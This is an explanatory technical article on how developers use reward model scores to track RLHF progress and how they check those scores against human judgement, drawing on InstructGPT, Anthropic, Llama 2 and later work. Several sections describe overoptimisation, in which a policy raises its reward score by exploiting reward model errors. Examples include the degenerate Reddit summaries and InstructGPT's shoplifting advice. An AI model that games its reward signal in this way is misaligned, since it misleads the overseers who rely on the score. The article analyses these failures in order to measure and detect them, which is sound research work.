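# How developers' technical reports track RLHF progress with their own reward models, and how they check the result

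## What a reward model measures and why developers track progress with it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards qualities that people recognise but struggle to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will choose, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

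Developers can measure progress on problems with checkable answers by counting how many the model gets right. For tasks without such answers, such as writing a letter of condolence, many developers rely between human tests on the score from the reward model they already train against. How much to trust that score depends on how it is produced.

### The training cycle

The cycle starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They got their starting model by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, who are usually called labelers. Labelers also ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons inside conversations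 for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each turn, the rater saw two replies and picked one to continue with.

Developers train the reward model on these comparisons. It is a language model with a new final layer, so it reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number instead of predicting the next word. Anthropic calls it a preference model. The policy, which is the chat model in training, then writes responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores each response, so this stage needs no human labels. A learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

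The policy's full reward also contains a penalty for straying from the model it started as. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write it as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain response. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so at $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the paper's main runs, the policy loses 0.15 of reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm gives the KL distance (for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

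Stiennon and colleagues use this KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep responses close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training. Developers set it at very different strengths. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which lowers the reward by less than 0.1 at the typical KL distances of below 100, and they suspected that they could have done without the penalty. In simulations where a second reward model stood in for human judgement, Gao and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that the penalty brought no measurable gain in simulated quality at a given KL distance.

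After training a policy, the developer can show its responses to raters, collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model and train a new policy. Each pass through these steps is a round. Bai and colleagues ran a round roughly every week for about five weeks. Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little training data, so they wanted comparisons between better responses than their earlier models could write. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same process but took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

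### From score to preference to Elo

For a pair in which the labeler preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, the reward model trains to reduce

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all pairs. If the preferred response scores 2.0 higher, the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the preferred response scores 2.0 lower it is 2.13.

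The formula treats $\sigma$ of the score difference as the probability that a labeler will prefer one response to the other, an assumption from Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. If labelers split 73 to 27 over pairs of a certain kind, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1.0, and a wider gap raises it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on generative models, gives the general result that training moves the predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the human data.

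A score difference therefore converts directly into a predicted preference. For a difference of 1.0,

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.0}} = 0.731$$

so the reward model predicts that labelers will choose the higher-scoring response 73.1% of the time. The same prediction fits on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and on which the difference between two ratings fixes the expected win rate. Elo uses powers of 10 and a divisor of 400 where the reward model uses powers of $e$, so one point of score equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues print the same factor. (Their win-rate formula beside it has no minus sign, so it gives a model's win rate only if the reader subtracts the model's rating from its opponent's.)

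| Score difference | Predicted preference | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 87 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 174 |
| 2.0 | 88.1% | 347 |
| 3.0 | 95.3% | 521 |

The first point of score adds 23 percentage points to the predicted preference and the third adds 7, so a curve that climbs steadily in score flattens when plotted as a win rate. Both human choices and a reward model's predictions can be expressed either in Elo or as scores. To keep the two apart, Bai and colleagues use Elo only for the choices of real raters and report the reward model's predictions as scores.

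A predicted preference of 88% means that labelers would reliably pick one response over the other, not that the response is much better. They might pick it because the other has a small but obvious flaw. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly raters preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues used that only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the remaining comparisons equally.

The conversion holds only between responses to the same prompt, because both scores in the loss share one $x$. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the loss, so training does not push the reward model to place different prompts on a common scale. A poem that scores 2.1 is not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 0.4. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens a single scale across domains to one rating system for chess, Go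 and poker. Developers do set a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shift all scores so that the labelers' own example answers average 0, and Stiennon and colleagues do the same with human-written summaries. This shift is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't remove the offsets between prompts.

Stiennon and colleagues discarded human-written summaries that were too short or too long, then reported that the discarded ones scored more than 0.5 lower on average and were therefore about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred. But each Reddit post in their data came with only one summary by its author, so the discarded and retained summaries belonged to different posts. Converting the score gap into a preference rate requires scores for different posts to share a scale, which the reward model's training loss does not enforce.

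Progress curves can avoid this problem if the developer scores snapshots (copies of the policy saved at different points in training) on the same prompts. Each prompt's offset then appears in every snapshot's average and cancels when one average is subtracted from another. This makes the gain between snapshots meaningful, although the level of the curve is still arbitrary. However, the average gain does not determine the win rate exactly. A policy that improves by 1.0 on every prompt has a predicted win rate of 73.1% over its earlier self. One that improves by 2.0 on half the prompts and not at all on the rest has the same average gain but a predicted win rate of 69.0%.

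### Why developers track the score

Bai and colleagues regard human comparison of snapshots as the rigorous test of a training run, but say that collecting the data is potentially "slow and expensive". The training set for Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of labeler hours, and their labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so detecting a small difference between two policies takes many judgements. The reward model already scores the policy's responses during training. A developer can therefore use it to compare snapshots along a run, or runs with different penalties, model sizes and data, with little computation beyond generating the responses.

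Because reward model scores are inexpensive, developers can also use them for tasks that wouldn't justify hiring a panel of human raters. For example, Bai and colleagues generated 17 responses to each prompt and printed the one that their reward model ranked in the middle, to avoid hand-picking the samples in their paper.

Another advantage of a fixed reward model is that its score for a given text stays the same over time, while human standards can change. Stiennon and colleagues were concerned that their labelers' standards might drift, so they repeated one reference comparison in most batches and found the result roughly constant. Bai and colleagues changed their pool of raters during the project and expected that the pool's quality had probably improved, which complicates comparisons between early and late human results.

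However, the policy has been trained to raise the score, so if training works, the score will rise whether the responses are getting better or the policy is finding responses that the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may exploit any failure of the reward model to gain reward, with no improvement that a human evaluator would notice. This risk grows as the policy moves away from the responses that labelers compared, because the reward model has less relevant data behind its scores. The scores are therefore least trustworthy at the end of training, when a developer most wants to report a gain.

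Overoptimisation is training that keeps raising the reward score after quality as people judge it has stopped rising or has fallen. Some authors define it more narrowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word only for the stage at which more reward strictly lowers true quality, an extreme case of Goodhart's law, under which optimising a metric makes it less useful as a metric. The broader definition is more useful for judging progress reports, because a reward curve that rises while quality stays flat already overstates the gain.

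### The 2020 summarisation experiment

Stiennon and colleagues showed the whole sequence in a language model trained to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained a series of policies against an early, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. This gave, for each policy, both the preference the reward model predicted and the preference people expressed.

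Under light optimisation the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, human preference fell short of the prediction and eventually became anti-correlated with it, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less. A developer who looked only at the reward curve would have seen steady progress throughout.

Three policies trained against this reward model with KL penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended at KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The paper also prints overoptimised samples from a policy that reached 250. One of these summaries begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The others repeat the same stock phrases about very different posts, and many end with a misspelt plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

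The pleas for help may come from the mix of posts in the dataset. About two thirds concerned relationships or relationship advice, where a summary that ends in a question is often right. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and appended "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original above the altered version only 34.3% of the time, while a larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, did so 74.5% of the time. Both models came later than the one in the overoptimisation experiment, so the link is a guess, but a policy trained to raise its score could exploit this kind of error.

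The reward model was still a useful training target. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at a KL distance of 18.0, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised against ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts word overlap with a reference text, and human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level. The experiment does not establish a safe KL distance for other projects, because it covered one narrow task and used an early, small reward model. Even within the paper, the distance depended on the method. Picking the best of many samples from the starting model gave about the same quality at a given reward as reinforcement learning did, but at a smaller KL distance.

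The decline was visible only because people had also judged the policies. Developers of chat models have since checked the reward score in four ways. They test the reward model's predictions against human labels, score the policy with a second reward model that wasn't used to train it, use another developer's model to pick the better of two responses, and give the new model to a random share of live users to see how their behaviour changes.

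## Selecting checkpoints by reward score: InstructGPT

The simplest use of a reward score is to choose which checkpoint to keep. Ouyang and colleagues made several such choices with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model they used to train InstructGPT. They used this reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, partly because 175-billion-parameter reward models needed far more compute to run and were sometimes unstable in training.

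### What OpenAI chose by score

OpenAI compared InstructGPT with a baseline of supervised models, which learn only by imitating labelers' example answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained these models for 16 epochs (passes through the training data), after trying several numbers of epochs and five to seven learning rates at each model size. They chose the final models by average reward score on a validation set, whose prompts came from customers with no data in the training set.

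The researchers also used reward scores to choose checkpoints of the models they compared with InstructGPT. To test whether public data could replace human feedback, they fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two datasets, FLAN and T0. Both are collections of existing language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rephrased as instructions. On FLAN, the reward score levelled off after about 400,000 examples, which they took as a sign that longer training was unlikely to improve human ratings. They kept the highest-scoring checkpoint, at 896,000 examples. For T0, they compared two runs with different batch sizes and learning rates, and again kept a checkpoint at 896,000 examples.

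The researchers also used the reward model to choose a prompt prefix for GPT-3. GPT-3 follows instructions more reliably if the prompt opens with a suitable prefix, so a fair comparison needs a good one. Two of the researchers competed to find it, each spending an hour looking and submitting his best two. They chose the prefix that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score on the validation prompts.

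Choosing the competitors by the score that InstructGPT was trained to raise gave them their best chance on that measure. It was also a fairly safe use of the reward model, because none of these models had been trained against it, so a high score was less likely to come from exploiting its errors. Picking the best of a few candidates still optimises for the score, but much more weakly than reinforcement learning, which updated the policy using 256,000 scored responses.

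### Why not validation loss?

The usual alternative is validation loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the exact words of example answers held back from training. For InstructGPT's supervised models, this loss began to worsen after one epoch, so a developer selecting by loss would have stopped there. But further training improved both the reward score and human preference ratings. Ouyang and colleagues used the reward score because they found it "more predictive of human preference results".

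The two measures can diverge because only the reward score depends on what the policy writes. Suppose a held-out response begins with "Certainly". Over several epochs, the policy lowers the probability of that opening from 50% to 10% because it now tends to start directly with the answer. The loss on that word rises from 0.69 to 2.30, although the policy's new response may be just as good.

Ouyang and colleagues don't report scores or ratings by epoch for this finding, so a reader can't see how large the improvement was or whether it continued to the sixteenth epoch. Later work using other measures of quality has also found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss isn't the best one. In *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), the lowest-loss checkpoint, from epoch 2, had a win rate of 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own and the win rate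 is adjusted for length. The checkpoint from epoch 11, chosen by judged win rate on 100 held-out prompts, had a win rate of 29.77%. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) covers models trained to carry out multi-step tasks. Loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the highest task success always came from the third epoch or later.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, finds that lower validation loss went with higher judged quality in 14 of 16 groups of runs that shared a base model, dataset and tuning method. Loss may therefore be adequate for comparing similar runs but still mislead about how long to train on the same examples, which is what OpenAI had to decide.

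A method of choosing checkpoints may beat validation loss but do little better than keeping the last checkpoint. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) compared selection methods across 60 runs on mathematics problems. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by loss by 0.71 percentage points, but beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Their tasks have exact answers and their training sets were small, so the result may not carry over to chat. But Ouyang and colleagues compare the reward score only with validation loss, so a developer who wants to copy their method should also compare it with keeping the last checkpoint.

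### Tuning the reinforcement learning runs

OpenAI relied much more on human ratings for the models trained against the reward model. The appendices contain reward curves for two settings, the pretraining coefficient and the KL coefficient, but the human ratings do not cover both equally.

Reinforcement learning made the policy worse on some public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD. To repair this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in further training on GPT-3's original text, weighted by a coefficient. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, coefficients of 20 or more restored the benchmark results but lowered the reward score on validation prompts. They chose 27.8. They also report, without a plot, that human ratings seemed insensitive to the exact value. If so, the reward score fell without a matching fall in human ratings.

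OpenAI also tried to restore the benchmark results by raising the KL penalty coefficient as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. The benchmark results never fully recovered, and the reward score fell sharply. For this coefficient, the paper does plot human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at both 0 and 2, and best around 0.01 and 0.02. The poor result at 0 is the more useful warning, because a developer tuning by reward score alone might have chosen that value. However, the reward and rating curves can't be compared directly to find where score and human opinion diverge, because the runs behind the reward curve left out the pretraining text and measured KL distance from GPT-3, while the human ratings are for models trained with that text included.

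Ouyang and colleagues also used human ratings to choose the final InstructGPT models. They trained policies at several learning rates, had people rate them, and kept the checkpoints with the highest ratings. These policies started from supervised models trained for only two epochs, at learning rates picked for low validation loss, rather than from the supervised models chosen by reward score.

| Choice | What decided it | Human ratings of the alternatives |
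|---|---|---|
| Final supervised models | Reward score | Stated to improve with more epochs; no figures |
| FLAN and T0 checkpoints | Reward score | None |
| Prefix for GPT-3 | Reward score | None |
| Learning rate of the starting models | Validation loss | None |
| Pretraining coefficient | Benchmarks and reward score | Stated to be insensitive; no figures |
| KL coefficient | Human ratings | Curve |
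| Final InstructGPT models | Human ratings | Results by learning rate |

Some developers select reinforcement learning checkpoints by the score they trained on. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand what a speaker implies, saves a checkpoint at every step and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on new questions, as marked by the same judge that supplied the training reward. Using new questions guards against memorisation, but a checkpoint that has learned to exploit the judge would do well on them too. The paper therefore reports its results on separate benchmarks.

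### The check with human labelers

OpenAI's main measure of success was labeler preference on a test set of prompts from customers who had supplied no training data. Labelers usually compared each model's outputs with those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which OpenAI chose as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models being compared. They preferred InstructGPT to this baseline in 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons. Even the FLAN and T0 checkpoints with the highest reward model scores did worse than the baseline, and labelers preferred them in 29.8 ± 2% and 26.8 ± 2% of comparisons, respectively.

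In direct comparisons, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the winning prefix 71 ± 4% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. The labeling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues don't say how these percentages count ties.

The comparison against GPT-3 with the prefix is more demanding, because GPT-3 without it often continues a prompt instead of answering it. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change much, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

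These results show that labelers preferred the finished models, but not that each choice made by reward score was right. Labelers would have had to rate the rejected checkpoints to test the choice of a supervised checkpoint, and a model trained for longer to test the FLAN plateau. InstructGPT would still have beaten GPT-3 easily if the reward model had picked the third-best checkpoint every time. The win rates also don't show whether the reward model predicted the size of the gain correctly. A preference of 85% corresponds to a score difference of about 1.7, but Ouyang and colleagues don't compare the final models' scores with the human results.

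The final evaluation also applied a different standard from the one the reward model had learned. Labelers were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they produced the training data. In the final evaluations, they were told to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness for most tasks, unless one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice.

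One example in the paper shows how the two standards can conflict. For a prompt asking how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT's response listed using quiet aisles, swapping bar codes and bribing an employee. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this response to the priority on helpfulness in training. GPT-3 produced a list of unrelated questions. A labeler following the training instructions would have good reason to prefer InstructGPT's response, while one following the final instructions might well prefer GPT-3's useless list.

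InstructGPT's high win rate therefore reflects well on the policy, which did well on criteria that its training had ranked lower. For example, on tasks where answers should use only information in the prompt, it made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The result is harder to interpret as a test of the reward model. If people had liked InstructGPT less than its scores implied, the cause could have been overoptimisation or the change in labelling instructions. A developer can separate the two by having labellers judge some of the test comparisons under the training instructions.

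### Labelers who produced no training data

A policy might also learn preferences peculiar to the roughly 40 contractors who labeled data for its reward model. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with held-out labelers, who came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test that the training labelers passed. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. They agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the training labelers, so they were not choosing carelessly or at random.

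The researchers ran a similar test on the reward model itself. They divided the training labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9%. (An appendix gives the same two figures, apparently swapped.) Since chance accuracy is 50%, the reward models' advantage over chance was 22.4 points for labelers in the training groups and 19.6 points, about seven eighths as large, for new labelers.

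Both tests are reassuring about individual labelers' quirks, but much less so about habits the labelers share. OpenAI wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. It told them to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. New labelers who follow similar instructions are likely to reward the same hedging. Like the training labelers, the held-out labelers also judged responses to other people's prompts without knowing what the customers wanted the responses for.

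The five-fold test is also limited as evidence for choosing checkpoints because it measures accuracy on single pairs of responses, while selection depends on average scores over many responses. A reward model that misjudges about 30% of pairs can still rank checkpoints correctly if its errors are unrelated to the differences between them. But if it overrates long responses and later checkpoints produce longer ones, averaging over more prompts won't correct the error.

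### Why the winning score is too high

Even an unbiased score becomes biased once a developer uses it to pick a winner. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each one's average score carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Some checkpoints will read too high and others too low, and the developer keeps the one that reads highest. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the winner's score is too high by

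$$0.1 \times 1.54 \approx 0.15$$

on average. Converted to a predicted preference, that is 53.8%, or about 27 Elo points, for an improvement that does not exist. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.06 for two checkpoints to 0.19 for twenty. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect one of its names, and it is also known as the winner's curse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) separates the error that all candidates share, because they are tested on the same items, from the error specific to each. Only the second inflates the winner's lead over the other candidates. A developer can estimate it from existing scores by taking the difference between two checkpoints' scores on each prompt, halving the variance of those differences and dividing by the number of prompts. With a variance of 8 and 400 prompts,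 the result is 0.01, and its square root is the 0.1 used in the example. InstructGPT's smallest validation set had 1,653 prompts. With the same variance, the noise would be about 0.05 and the bias in the top score among ten equally good checkpoints about 0.08.

Real checkpoints differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's apparent lead over the average checkpoint is 0.22 by Hu and Tang's formula, and half of that lead is real. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score is still sensible, but the developer should not report the score used to pick it.

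*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a team that picked checkpoints by their results on 36 questions. When the team retested them on 500 samples, their peak results fell by 7 to 11 percentage points. The version that had ranked first was still the best of its family, but most of its lead had been noise.

Human votes are subject to the same effect. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. OpenAI chose its final policies by highest human rating, so luck played some part in that choice too, and the winners' ratings would overstate their quality.

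The remedy is to rescore the selected checkpoint and the model it is meant to improve on, using prompts that were not used in the selection. Luck on the first set of prompts does not carry over to the second, so the average bias disappears. Hu and Tang tested this on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best. With the same 16 test items reused throughout, the final score exceeded accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a developer needs a large enough set of unused prompts.

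OpenAI used validation prompts when it selected checkpoints by reward score, and it based its headline results on human judgements from a separate test set, so chance variation in the reward scores could not inflate the reported win rates. If it had instead scored the selected checkpoints on the test prompts with the same reward model, the chance variation would also have averaged out, but any tendency of the reward model to overrate hedging would have raised the scores on both sets of prompts.

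## Testing the reward model against human labels

To find errors such as a tendency to overrate hedging, a developer has to compare the reward model's choices with people's. The basic test uses pairs of responses that labelers compared but that the developer left out of the reward model's training data. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the response the labeler preferred, so random guessing gives 50%.

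### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat model it released under that name. Labelers supplied about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and the researchers held out 1,000 from each batch for testing. Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, they trained a separate reward model for each. They tested these two models, two public reward models and GPT-4 on the held-out comparisons, asking GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers.

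| Judge | Meta's helpfulness pairs | Meta's safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Open Assistant | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% |

Meta's reward models had an advantage here because only they had trained on Meta's labels. SteamSHP-XL's accuracy on safety was below 50%, meaning that labelers more often chose the response it ranked lower. Bai and colleagues found the same effect at Anthropic: reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality. A developer therefore needs a test set for each quality the reward model is supposed to measure.

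A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the pairs it is tested on. The helpfulness reward model that scored 63% was 72.0% accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80.0% on SHP, a public preference dataset from Stanford. Meta's labelers had to choose a response even when they were unsure, and Touvron and colleagues kept those pairs in the test set, whereas Anthropic discarded its raters' weakest preferences. Accuracy figures from two developers are therefore comparable only if both used the same pairs.

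Small test sets also make the measured accuracy less precise. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 63% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so one weekly batch is not enough to confirm a one-point improvement.

### Clear differences and close calls

Meta's labelers also recorded how much better their chosen response was, which allowed Touvron and colleagues to break the accuracy figures down.

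| Labeler's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness reward model, helpfulness pairs | Safety reward model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

If each rating had been equally common, the overall accuracies would have been 66.0% and 72.9%. The actual figures are lower because the test sets contain many close pairs. A developer could raise the overall accuracy by removing those pairs, without changing the reward model.

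Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. This is plausible for training, where the reward model is mainly used to steer the policy away from bad responses, but less convincing for tracking progress. Two snapshots from the same run, or policies from successive rounds, often write similar responses, so the lower rows of the table better indicate how well the reward model can distinguish between their responses to a single prompt.

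### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while calibration also depends on how much higher. To test calibration, a developer groups held-out pairs by score difference and calculates the accuracy in each group. If labelers choose the higher-scoring response in only 60% of pairs with a difference near 1.0, instead of the predicted 73%, the reward model is overconfident.

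Bai and colleagues ran this test with 35% of their data held out, instead of their usual 5%, to get more reliable figures. Their reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning labelers chose the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the models predicted. Bai and colleagues concluded that a reward gain should lead to a predictable preference among users, as long as the users resemble the raters and the scores stay within the tested range.

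Reinforcement learning pushes responses towards high scores, where the reward models were less accurate. When Bai and colleagues tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated reward model, which should be right only 62% of the time when scores differ by 0.5. Lower accuracy at high scores therefore doesn't by itself show poor calibration, but Bai and colleagues report that calibration also weakened there.

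A reward model that is well calibrated on average can still make confident mistakes. In one test, Anthropic's reward models compared two human-written answers to a question about US presidential elections. In one, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was a fluent explanation that falsely claimed a candidate needs 250 electoral votes. The reward models strongly preferred the false answer, possibly because they had trained only on text from language models.

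Meta used "well calibrated" in a different sense. Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate the quality of each answer from 1 to 7, then compared the ratings with the reward scores. This comparison can show whether answers with higher ratings tend to get higher scores. That is useful because Meta wanted to use the scores of single answers as a measure of quality, and the training loss doesn't place different prompts on a common scale. The comparison can't show that a score difference of 1.0 corresponds to a 73% preference, because the ratings aren't probabilities. Scores could rise steadily with ratings and still exaggerate the size of every improvement.

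Meta's training loss makes such exaggeration likely. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference, with a larger margin when labelers reported a stronger preference:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

If labelers split 80 to 20 over a certain kind of pair, the loss without a margin is lowest when the scores differ by 1.39, which converts to a predicted preference of 80%. With a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2.15, which converts to 90%. The margin improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, especially on clearly different responses, so a margin can improve accuracy while harming calibration.

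Meta also checked a cut-off of 0.15 on the safety score, which was expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the test responses that scored below the cut-off, 89% were unsafe, so a low score was good evidence of a problem. But the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe responses, so a higher score was weak evidence that a response was safe.

Another Meta team had less success comparing scores across prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chat models that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team considered using low average scores to find prompts that the policy handled badly, but found that the scores often reflected features such as response length and the number of conversation turns. A developer who wants to use the level of a score, and not just differences between responses to the same prompt, should test the scores on a range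 of prompts, as Meta did for Llama 2.

### Accuracy on the newest policy's outputs

A held-out test set gets out of date as the policy changes. Touvron and colleagues warn that reward model accuracy can fall quickly without examples from the latest policy, so they collected new comparisons before each round. Nie and colleagues measured this by testing four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Each reward model was trained on all the data up to the date shown.

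| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

These figures are for recorded conversations in which annotators judged the final responses. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, the reward model's accuracy on later batches was 50.0% to 54.6%, little or no better than guessing. Training on a new batch raised accuracy on that batch sharply without reducing it much on earlier ones.

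The September reward model's 72.5% would therefore have overstated how well it could judge an October policy. The relevant figure is closer to 57%. A developer can get this kind of figure without extra labelling by testing the current reward model on each new batch before training on it.

Part of the drop could come from differences in the batches' prompts and characters rather than from changes in the policy. Some of the responses also came from prompts that told a model to rewrite an answer. Nie and colleagues kept their annotation guidelines largely constant, so a change in labelling standards is a less likely explanation. They also filtered out pairs with large differences in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model couldn't rely on those features. This would tend to lower accuracy, but it makes the figures more informative about response quality.

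A reward model can remain less accurate on responses from newer policies even after training on such responses. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a reward model on data from three sources: their initial model, the best of several samples from that model as ranked by an earlier reward model, and policies trained with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on held-out pairs from these sources was 74%, 70% and 67% respectively. A complete lack of relevant examples can't explain the decline. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of choosing between better responses, although the reward model also had less than half as many comparisons from the trained policies as from the ranked samples. Accuracy can therefore fall from one round to the next even if the reward model is improving, so a developer should test the old and new reward models on the same pairs.

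### Noise in the labels

No reward model can match every choice of labelers who disagree with one another. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, this would mean that about 84% of labelers shared the majority view on each one, since

$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

and a perfect reward model would be 84% accurate. If labelers instead all agreed on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, they would again agree 73% of the time, but a perfect reward model would be only 73% accurate. The 72% accuracy in OpenAI's five-fold test is thus somewhere between nearly perfect and 12 points short.

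At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 sampled comparisons. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. Training on many labels may have averaged out some of the individual crowdworkers' mistakes.

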